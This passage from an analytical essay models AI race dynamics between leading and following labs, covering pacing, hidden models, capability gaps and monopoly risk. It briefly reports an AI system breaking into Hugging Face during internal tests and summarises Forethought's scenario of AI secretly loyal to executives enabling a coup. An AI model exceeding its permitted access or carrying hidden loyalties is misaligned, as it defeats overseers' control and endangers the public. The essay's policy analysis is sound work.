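In the pacing profile, the follower stops once it is level with the leader because stopping is in its interest. A fast follower in the strict sense would never move ahead of the leader, even if it would benefit from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse such a firm, but their equations cover the simplest case, in which the follower is already level and copies every advance immediately.

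If the leader speeds up, this follower's capability rises equally fast, so the leader's profits grow at α − β per unit of progress, not α. The leader therefore does best to pace whenever the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff. In the example, pacing is worth 0.40 to the leader and racing 0.34. If the leader could rely on the follower to behave this way, there would be no danger of two firms in the middle region ending up racing.

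If the rival stopped developing, pacing would be worth 0.50 to the leader and racing 0.47. In this example, the leader would slow down if its rival stopped or only matched it, and would race if its rival refused to stop. The critics' conclusion holds only if the leader expects the follower to carry on.

A follower that only matches the leader can even make the leader more cautious than a rival that stands still would. Suppose the risk of disaster is the same, 0.9, at every distance above the threshold. If the rival stood still, the leader would prefer racing (0.53) to pacing (0.50), because it would keep everything it gained. If a follower copied it immediately, the leader would still prefer to pace.

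Real followers need weeks or months to copy a model, so the leader still gains something from moving ahead. And below the lower cutoff, the leader races even if its follower only matches it.

### Why a smaller gap can favour slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh plot the leader's choices on a diagram with the frontier's distance above the threshold on the horizontal axis and the gap between the firms on the vertical axis. When both firms race, the gap stays the same and the firms move right, towards greater danger. When the leader pauses, the firms move down and left, because the follower closes the gap while safety catches up. When the leader paces on the threshold, the firms move straight down until the gap is zero.

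In the diagram's example, where safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, a leader on the threshold paces no matter how far behind the follower is. Above the threshold, the leader's choice can depend on how far it is above the threshold and how far ahead of the follower. Two level firms would pause if they were less than about 0.8 above the threshold and race if they were higher. A leader with a follower some way behind may race a little further before pausing, or never pause. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a larger gap can turn pausing into racing but never the reverse.

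This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' result that a larger lead allows more safety. Their race has a single winner, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader keeps earning after the follower catches up. The full benefit of slowing down begins only when both firms are level, so a leader with a larger lead waits longer for it.

The same formulas show how much the gap matters in the example where safety advances at half of full speed. Racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader in every row of this table:

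| Gap | Time until the firms are level | Value of slowing down if the follower then paces | Value of slowing down if the follower keeps racing | Chance of pacing needed to justify slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3827 | 0.3418 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3699 | 0.3396 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.3534 | 0.3368 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.3444 | 0.3352 | None is enough |

With a gap of 0.10, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the follower will pace once level. This threshold is low because the leader would lose much less by being wrong than it would gain by being right. When the gap is more than about 0.29, the leader does better by racing than by slowing down immediately, even if it is certain that the follower will pace.

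Fudenberg and Koh remark that a follower has a reason to catch up at full speed, because a slower follower makes waiting less attractive to the leader. If the follower in the example developed at three-quarters speed, the leader would wait twice as long, and its gain from slowing down rather than racing would fall from about 0.025 to 0.005. In this model, a lab that wants the leader to slow down should catch up quickly and then stop.

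These percentages depend on the chosen numbers and on the assumption that the leader learns what the follower is doing as soon as the two are level. If the follower could secretly move ahead, the leader would lose more by trusting it.

Another model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a reason to expect more pressure when firms are level. It has two firms, each of which can stop developing but can't restart. In one version, they share a market according to their relative capabilities. A firm far ahead already has most of the customers, so it gains few more by progressing, while a firm that is level can still gain many. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, but two competing firms could go as far as 3.5. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond that point, because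 a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Both papers also cover the case where firms learn about each other late. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model stays hidden for a fixed time, the lag, before its developer releases it. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, then races forever.

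A firm that breaks the arrangement can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. This gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which its rival can never close because neither firm can go faster than full speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

The following figures use the same values of α, β and g as before, with a discount rate of 3 and a risk that is the same at every distance above the threshold:

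| Risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | No lag is short enough |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a risk of 0.6, even a short lag in detection breaks the arrangement. At a risk of 1 or more, secrecy doesn't matter, because neither firm would want to move ahead of the threshold even if nobody noticed. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so firms may race even when they could sustain pacing.

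The problem is probably worse for real AI companies. In this version of the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A real company can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI systems can do harm during internal tests.

Some researchers expect more of this secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on what labs would do with models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought a lab would train a large model, keep it back, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly to prevent others from copying the original. A rival that studied only the cheaper models would underestimate the lab's capabilities.

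### Whether a leader can verify a follower's restraint

When a follower releases a model as good as the leader's, the leader learns the minimum the follower can do. The follower may have nothing better, or it may have a stronger model it hasn't released. Years of matching the leader without overtaking it would be some evidence of restraint, but a lab that had been trying and failing to overtake would have the same record.

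Statements of strategy aren't much help either. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that the company's strategy was "to really play a very tight second", three to six months behind the frontier. NBC San Diego reported that he gave lower cost as one reason. That November, after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI, Microsoft set up a team to work on superintelligence. In *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the company meant to catch up.

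By April 2026 Suleyman was saying, "We must deliver the absolute frontier," and aiming for state-of-the-art models by 2027 (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). Yet in the same week he told Albergotti that there was an "enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier," though Albergotti suspected he would rather be leading (*Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI*, 2026). Two months later Suleyman said Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the best models of a few months earlier and had the resources to catch up (Semafor, *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*).

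Microsoft had described a business strategy, not a safety commitment, so it broke no promise. But a leader that relied on the 2025 interview would have been wrong within about a year. A follower that stays behind to save money has no reason to stay there once it can afford to lead. Anthropic, which had given safety reasons for holding back, also went on to lead.

A leader would therefore need evidence from inside the follower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than released ones. It suggests methods such as cyber-espionage, informants and interviews by international authorities, most of which are available to governments but not to a rival company.

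Current laws provide little of this evidence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that these summaries are confidential and that neither law provides for independent verification. The summaries go to state officials, so they can't reassure competitors, who never see them.

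*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report test scores for their internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would share details of how they use their computing power only with regulators or outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements if those details might intensify racing. A developer that didn't count its latest gains as a major update could still make almost three months of progress without its rivals knowing.

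Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each lab, as Amodei has proposed, could shorten the lag or remove it. An evaluator might confirm that a follower has no model stronger than the leader's best release, without revealing how the follower's models work. This wouldn't prove that the follower will still be holding back next year. But if the leader quickly learns that the follower has moved ahead, it can respond before the gap becomes large, so it has less need to know the follower's intentions.

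Quick detection may not be enough if the firms distrust each other deeply. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happens. If that seems likely enough, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When trust is intermediate, faster detection can even destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops first. Only much faster detection restores the equilibrium. A firm can also end this standoff by committing itself first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study in which rivals slow down if one company can convincingly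 commit to more safety and slower development, which can leave all of them better off. A follower that means to stop at parity would therefore gain from being able to prove it.

### What the model leaves out

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms. If a leader and its follower pace while a third lab races past them, the third lab determines the level of danger, and the other two have given up profits for little benefit. So a follower's restraint is useful only if the labs behind it are also restrained or too far back to matter. In the simpler setting of *Racing to Ruin*, where firms immediately see when another stops, the limit on how far they go also holds for more than two firms.

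Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety progresses at a fixed rate. In practice, a company that pauses could move researchers and computing power to safety work, which would raise the threshold faster and make pausing more attractive. But if Anthropic is right that some safety methods can only be developed on very capable models, slower capability research might also slow safety research. Fudenberg and Koh further assume that firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies don't know this, so two labs could both sincerely try to stay below it and disagree about whether they had passed it.

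Development costs nothing in the model. A real company that slows down saves money, at least on computing power, which would favour pacing. But it also has to justify the slowdown to investors who paid for growth.

The assumption that both firms have the same top speed may matter most. Under it, a paused leader can always resume at the follower's pace, and a racing leader never pulls further ahead. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the more capable lab may also become the faster one. A leader that let a follower draw level could then fall behind for good if the follower got even a few weeks ahead. To take that risk, it would need a chance of restraint much higher than 17 per cent.

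## How much one follower adds to the race

When the closest follower withdraws, the leader's lead grows only by the gap between that follower and the next developer. If the leader's rivals are two and three months behind, its lead grows by one month if the closer rival withdraws and doesn't change if the other does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a race model close to Armstrong and colleagues' and also measures rivalry by the gap between the most capable firm and the second most capable.

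A follower can argue that its withdrawal would make little difference because another lab would be almost as close behind. This defence is fair for one lab deciding alone, but it is misleading about followers as a group. In a race with rivals two, three and eight months behind the leader, the leader's margin would grow by one month if only the nearest rival withdrew, and not at all if only the second did. If both withdrew, the margin would grow from two months to eight, which is enough for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example. A government considering a rule for every lab should therefore count six months, even though a lab considering only its own withdrawal should count one.

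Even in a crowded field, one team's withdrawal can matter a lot. Armstrong and colleagues draw capabilities at random, so the average gap between neighbouring teams is the same throughout the ranking. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's average gap over the next team therefore doubles, however many teams there are. With five teams and µ = 1, it rises from a sixth to a third. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can then choose a safety level of about 0.67 instead of 0.33.

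How much a real follower takes from the leader depends on how the labs are actually spaced.

### How far apart the labs are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best released score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress.

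GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead with a score of 126.5, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the index doesn't settle the dispute over whether Anthropic had passed the frontier or only reached it.

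On the same scores, the next rival model after Opus to beat the original GPT-4 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, about ten weeks later. If Anthropic had held Opus back and Google had still released the same model on the same day, OpenAI would have gone unmatched for roughly ten more weeks. By May OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with better models, so its actual lead over Google was larger than this comparison suggests.

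Since then the top model has changed much more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes since Claude 3 Opus took first place, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But this count includes changes in which a company replaced its own model. In Epoch's list, seven of the 12 changes between September 2024 and June 2026 were from one OpenAI model to another. OpenAI held first place for all but 39 days of those 21 months. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days, before Anthropic took first place in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5.

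What a follower's withdrawal would have given the leader varied a good deal between August 2025 and August 2026. The table converts the gaps between each company's best released models into months, using the trend of 14 points a year:

| Date | Leader | Nearest rival | Lead in months | Next in line | Lead if the nearest rival withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | xAI | 2.6 | Google | 3.6 |
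| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | Google | 1.7 | Anthropic | 4.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.0 | Google | 6.1 |
| 2 August 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | 0.7 | Moonshot | 4.4 |

In August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's lead would have grown by only about a month if its nearest rival had withdrawn. In August 2026, Anthropic's lead would have grown by nearly four months, because Anthropic and its nearest rival were almost level and everyone else was well behind. The next-in-line defence was therefore weak for those two companies and strong for all the others. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI were between five and seven and a half months behind, and none of them could have widened Anthropic's lead by leaving.

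These figures are approximate. The 90 per cent interval around Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, which equals over five months of progress. An earlier edition of Epoch's scores put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic in June. The finding that the two companies were close together, with a gap behind them, is more reliable than their order. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so the gaps have probably changed.

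By August 2026, the two nearest developers after OpenAI and Anthropic were both Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. An agreement that removed every American follower would therefore have left the leader four to 14 months ahead, and close to four months ahead in August 2026.

### Followers that publish their models

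Developers of open-weight models are harder to remove from the race, because other people can keep improving a model after its maker stops. Even if every other company with closed models withdrew, the leader would be only as far ahead as its lead over the best open-weight models.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by four months on average between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its estimate for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the current trend.

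The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may come from private testers using outside companies that run open-weight models badly. Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, described on its page *Open-weight models*, shows a lag of about seven months.

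A leader with no closed rivals might therefore have a margin of four to eight months. Bostrom's six months of control work falls in the middle of that range, so it is unclear whether the leader would have enough time even if every closed follower withdrew.

### What released models leave out

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic was five months behind OpenAI on public scores, but it overtook OpenAI 47 days later. Earlier in April, Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public, so it hadn't caught up by doing five months of research in seven weeks. Its internal capability was probably much closer to OpenAI's than its products suggested, and may have been ahead.

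Epoch acknowledges that its index includes only models with enough public test results, and that companies sometimes hold back their best models "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". Mythos Preview shows that labs hold back models for different lengths of time, so the gaps between released models can differ from the gaps between internal ones.

Withdrawal can also mean different things. A follower that stopped selling new models but kept training them would drop out of the ranking of public models and keep its place in the ranking of internal ones. The leader would stop losing customers to it, but a leader worried about who reaches very powerful AI first would gain no time.

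News coverage can make followers look closer than they are. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, an "Opus-like model", within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch scored GLM-5 almost 9 points below Opus 4.6 and about level with OpenAI's models from spring 2025. A rival release a week later may take some of the leader's price-sensitive customers even if the leader's technical lead is longer than a week.

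### Money, chips, staff and methods

A follower attracts investment, buys chips, hires researchers and develops methods that others copy, so its presence may change how far along other labs are. The next-in-line argument leaves out these effects because it assumes that the other labs' positions stay the same when a follower leaves.

Chips show why it is hard to tell whether a follower speeds up the race or slows it down. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of computing power to process them. When chips are this scarce, most of what a follower buys is no longer available to other labs. The follower might even slow the leader slightly by making chips harder to get.

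Over several years, the follower's demand gives chip makers and power companies a reason to expand. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, so supply does respond to demand. But that growth was in line with Epoch's earlier projection, and a dozen AI developers contributed to the demand. One follower's share in increasing the chip supply is probably small, but it isn't zero.

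Training an experienced researcher takes longer than making a chip. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the field had the same number of experts, now split between two companies. OpenAI lost people who knew how to build its models and may have slowed down for a time. A second lab also trains newcomers, who can later leave for a third. On net, a follower could slow the race in the year it starts and speed it up a few years later.

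There is little evidence on how much of the money invested in a follower is new and how much would have gone to the leader anyway. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, AMD's presence lowered the two chip makers' total research spending, so a second company does not always add to the total. But the AI market is much less settled, and some investors presumably want a stake in any credible lab that will take their money.

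Methods are the resource a follower most clearly adds, because one lab's use of a method doesn't stop another lab from using it. In Fast Company Middle East, the AI policy researcher Shayne Longpre says that much progress now comes from changes developers make after the first stage of training, such as further reinforcement learning or giving a model longer to reason. Others can adopt these changes without training a new model from scratch. Rivals can also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a cheaper model on them. Someone reportedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract how it reasons.

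A follower gives would-be copiers a second model to distil. This hardly matters while the leader sells its own best model, since copiers can distil that one directly. It matters more when the leader restricts access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and a follower then sells an equally capable model to anyone. In that case, the next developers in line are as close as they are only because of the follower, so if the follower withdrew, the leader would gain more time than one would estimate from the ranking.

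### Splitting a fixed pool

Two recent models rest on opposite assumptions about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume the industry has a fixed pool, so a follower takes its chips and staff from other firms. In their model, the follower still increases the danger, because a more divided industry puts more of its resources into speed.

In the model, building AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, AGI is so dangerous that building it has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

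Suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to anyone else, that a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. Winning is then worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), and losing to another firm is worth −8 (−0.4 × 20). Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would still rather win than lose. With payoffs like these, a company's leaders could sincerely fear the technology and still keep building it. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

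This gives a follower a stronger excuse than the next-in-line argument does. Above the critical size, a firm that leaves gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to everyone else's mistakes. But each firm that joins pushes the market towards that size, so the excuse depends partly on harm the followers themselves have done.

Giving each firm more resources, such as chips, always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical size, it raises the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the fixed-pool assumption is right, a follower's withdrawal would leave fewer competitors with more resources each. Both changes would reduce the risk below the critical size, but above it the extra resources would cancel some of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

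However, not every entrant makes the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious, publicly backed project can improve it, and according to the Harris School's account, such a project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. A private lab that put safety first might have a similar effect, but it has to keep its investors, whereas a government can finance a project that never wins.

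### Two labs, three labs, four labs

Gan assumes the opposite about resources. Each lab in his model has its own computing power, so a new lab adds to the total and a departing lab reduces it. Because the labs are also equally capable, one lab's exit doesn't give any of the others a lead, but it does change how fast they choose to go.

The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, which makes every later stage less dangerous. A lab keeps slowing down until one more month of delay no longer reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe, added up) by at least

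Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the labs are worth together at the end. With three labs, Gan uses r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so a month of delay has to cut the hazard by about 0.083 before a lab will accept it. A common rule that set the same pace for every lab, to maximise their joint profits, would accept a month of delay for a cut of only 0.0025.

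Most of the difference arises because a lab that speeds up alone takes some of its rivals' chances of winning the prize, while nobody's chances change if all labs speed up together. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
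| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a third lab to two shortens the takeoff by almost ten months. A fourth shortens it by another three and a half months, and a fifth changes nothing, because the labs already spend everything except the 5 per cent that the model reserves for safety. As in the next-in-line argument, one more lab matters less when there are already several. The takeoff can finish in under six years even at 0.06 per cent because the labs' total computing power doubles every six months.

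Gan's calibration is illustrative. His figures for three racing labs, 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to reproduce those figures. The figures for two and four labs then follow from the model. If he starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

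He also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows. But in the cases he calculated, from one lab to five, each added lab still raises the overall risk.

None of the labs in Gan's model is a fast follower. Suppose there are only two labs, and one always finishes exactly three months after the other, however fast the leader goes. The leader can't improve its odds by speeding up, so the prize no longer gives it a reason to hurry. By Gan's formula, the leader would then accept a month of delay for a hazard cut of 0.005 or less, compared with 0.05 when its one rival is racing too. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the same result for an instant copier, and both results have the same weakness, which is that the leader has to believe the follower will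 never try to win.

A follower might also make the prize depend less on speed, since customers can expect an equally good alternative soon. When Gan halves κ, the value of a head start, with three labs in the race, the takeoff lasts 29.4 months, slightly longer than with two labs and the original κ. So a third lab that halved κ would roughly cancel the speedup it caused by joining. Whether any follower has such a large effect is unknown.

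### When only one lab holds back

The closest thing in Gan's model to a single lab's withdrawal is a case in which one of the three labs slows down and the others are free to respond:

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs slowed to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

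If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is about 27 per cent of what would be achieved if every lab made the same cut. In the two milder cases, a lab acting alone also achieves less than a third of the benefit.

The table can support either side. An 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would be an enormous achievement for one company, and it is close to the 22-point difference between three racing labs and two. But it would still leave the risk far above 6 per cent, and the lab that slows down gives up most of its chance at the prize. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't last, because each could gain by breaking it.

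Gan is less optimistic about how rivals respond than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is relative to the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. With four labs, they slow down only if the prize is more than eight times that value. Gan models three labs and sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, although a large one does slow them.

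The threshold rises quickly with the number of labs, so when a follower in a crowded field pulls back, its rivals are more likely to speed up. With only two labs, the threshold is zero, and when one pulls back, the other always slows down a little. This suggests that restraint by OpenAI or Anthropic would have drawn the most favorable response in August 2026, when they were close together and well ahead of everyone else, provided each regarded the other as its only serious rival.

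### If every lab published its findings

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab publishes its capability findings at once, each chooses the same pace as under the common rule, with a takeoff of 69 months. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so a lab that does more research moves everyone forward equally and can't get ahead. The contest for the prize therefore has no effect on its pace. The lab also bears the full danger of its own research, because that research makes every lab's systems more capable. If the contest were removed but the labs kept separate frontiers, takeoff would take 55 months.

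A fast follower brings the industry slightly closer to this. The leader's advantage lasts weeks or months instead of a year, which is one reason to doubt that a shorter lead always means a faster race. But the leader still has a head start and its private research, and Gan warns that each restores some of the reason to hurry.

Publication might also bring more labs close to the frontier, as Bostrom feared. In Gan's ideal case this would do no harm, because labs choose the coordinated pace regardless of how many there are. If publication is delayed, the number of labs matters again, and the newcomers add to the pressure to race. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, which Gan leaves out of the model. That would matter a great deal to a leader whose nearest rivals are Moonshot and Alibaba.

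## Whether a close follower prevents monopoly

Defenders of close followers can accept that these followers put some pressure on the leader and still argue that a leader with no close rival would be worse. The economic argument is that such a leader could raise its prices and keep newcomers out for good. The political argument is that a leader whose AI speeds up its own research might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and its executives could then gain power over governments as well as markets. A rival a few months behind might keep prices down but still be too late to prevent that.

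### How a lead could become permanent

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes several forces that could push AI towards monopoly. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Training costs are also rising fast, and unless the market grows as quickly, it can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, many of which lost money for years until all but a few gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

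User data could add to the leader's advantage, because customers' conversations become training data, which improves the model and attracts more customers. But Korinek and Vipra don't consider this data the main source of improvement, and they cite research showing that it can even favour a company that is behind, if extra data quickly becomes less useful. People also tend to stay with the product they know, which helps the leader. That advantage can't be overwhelming in AI, though, since Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's within a few years.

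The most worrying force toward monopoly is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with better internal models than its rivals can use them to write code and do research, so it builds its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the one after it. Unless progress gets harder too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead.

This loop widens the gap in capability more reliably than the gap in time. A follower that reaches the leader's current level will have tools as good as the leader has now. If it also has as many chips and equally good staff, it can repeat the leader's progress on the same schedule, so a two-month lead stays at two months however fast both labs are moving. To lengthen its lead, the leader has to use its advantage in some other way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, lists three ways it could do this: buying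 more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.

### From a research lead to political power

Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A few executives or officials with sole access to such systems could break into military computers or quickly build their own weapons. They could also train later AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, so a government might buy AI that appeared to serve it but actually obeyed them.

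Rival labs make it harder for the leader to gain a monopoly. A lab with comparable AI might detect a hidden loyalty in the leader's AI that an auditor with much weaker AI may miss. Governments can buy military systems from more than one supplier. And a lab that has to compete for customers has a reason to sell its best systems, which gives everyone else access to similar abilities.

Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when only one project is developing frontier AI, but still serious when there are several. A rival doesn't prevent power from concentrating inside a company. If AI systems take over most of the research, a chief executive might have access to AI capabilities that the company's staff don't know about, and the same could happen at the follower.

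Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI far more capable than the systems that existed then. No one has attempted a coup with such AI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how much a second lab would reduce the danger.

### How close the second lab has to be

A follower can hold down the leader's prices even if its model is months behind. Suppose the leader's model is worth $100 a month to a customer. Without any alternative, the leader could charge up to $100. Now suppose a follower sells a model that is six months older, and worth $80 to the customer, at its cost of $10. The customer gains $70 by choosing the follower, so the leader can charge at most $30. If the follower closed the gap to two months and its model were worth $93, the leader's maximum price would fall by only another $13, to $17, so most of the benefit to customers comes from having a follower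 at all.

The example assumes that an older model can do most of what the customer wants. If only the newest model can do a task, such as finding a flaw in heavily protected software, a follower six months behind can't offer a substitute, so the leader can set its price without competition until the follower catches up.

A runaway research lead is different because, as in Gan's scenario, a lead of a few months can become a very large gap in capability. Suppose the amount of research that a lab's AI can do doubles at regular intervals, and that the follower repeats the leader's progress after a fixed delay:

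| Time to double | Leader's research capacity with a two-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.2 times the follower's | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |

If the doubling time fell from eight months to one, a follower now two months behind would have to be about a week behind to keep the gap as small as before. A follower that is close enough today might therefore not be close enough later, though these doubling times are only illustrative.

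How close a follower must be to prevent a monopoly also depends on how long the leader would need to make its position permanent, which nobody knows. If that took a year, a rival eight months behind could still stop it, and the leader would have the six months for control work that Bostrom's example requires. If it took two months, the rival would have to be less than two months behind, and the leader couldn't spend six months on safety without being overtaken. In that case, no gap would both prevent a monopoly and leave enough time for safety, unless the follower also held back.

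The argument that followers prevent monopoly therefore works best for those least likely to intensify racing. A lab several months behind can restrain prices while leaving the leader some room to slow down. A lab close enough to prevent a runaway lead also puts the most pressure on the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Fudenberg and Koh's results, a close follower can instead make slowing down more attractive, but only if the leader expects the follower to slow down too once it catches up.

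A fast follower in the strict sense matches only released models, which further limits it as a check on research. If the leader uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and the follower needs another month to match it, the follower is five months behind what the leader is using. It can prevent a runaway lead only if its internal models are much closer to the leader's than its products are. Anthropic's early plan, as listeners remembered it, would have met this condition, but rivals see a lab with such models as one that could overtake them.

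### Prices and leadership since GPT-4

The record so far counts against an early monopoly. In September 2023, when GPT-4 had no close rival, Vipra and Korinek concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition only behind the frontier. By November 2024 they described fierce competition at the frontier too. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, 16 labs had models above the original GPT-4, and users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked lab's only about 58 per cent of the time.

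OpenAI cut the price per token of its GPT-4 models by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They also noted that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place in a ranking of models, as it did when Google overtook it in August 2024. The rivalry that lowered prices seems to have hastened releases too.

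The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", made up of the models that offer the best performance at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and models typically stayed on it for only a few months.

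This is good evidence that customers have a choice, but weaker evidence about whether one developer has a runaway lead. A cheap model can be on the economic frontier while being far less capable than the best one, so the eight developers on that frontier aren't necessarily close to the leader. Competition also doesn't explain all of the fall in prices. Better chips and methods reduce costs, and even a monopolist might have passed on some of the savings to attract more customers.

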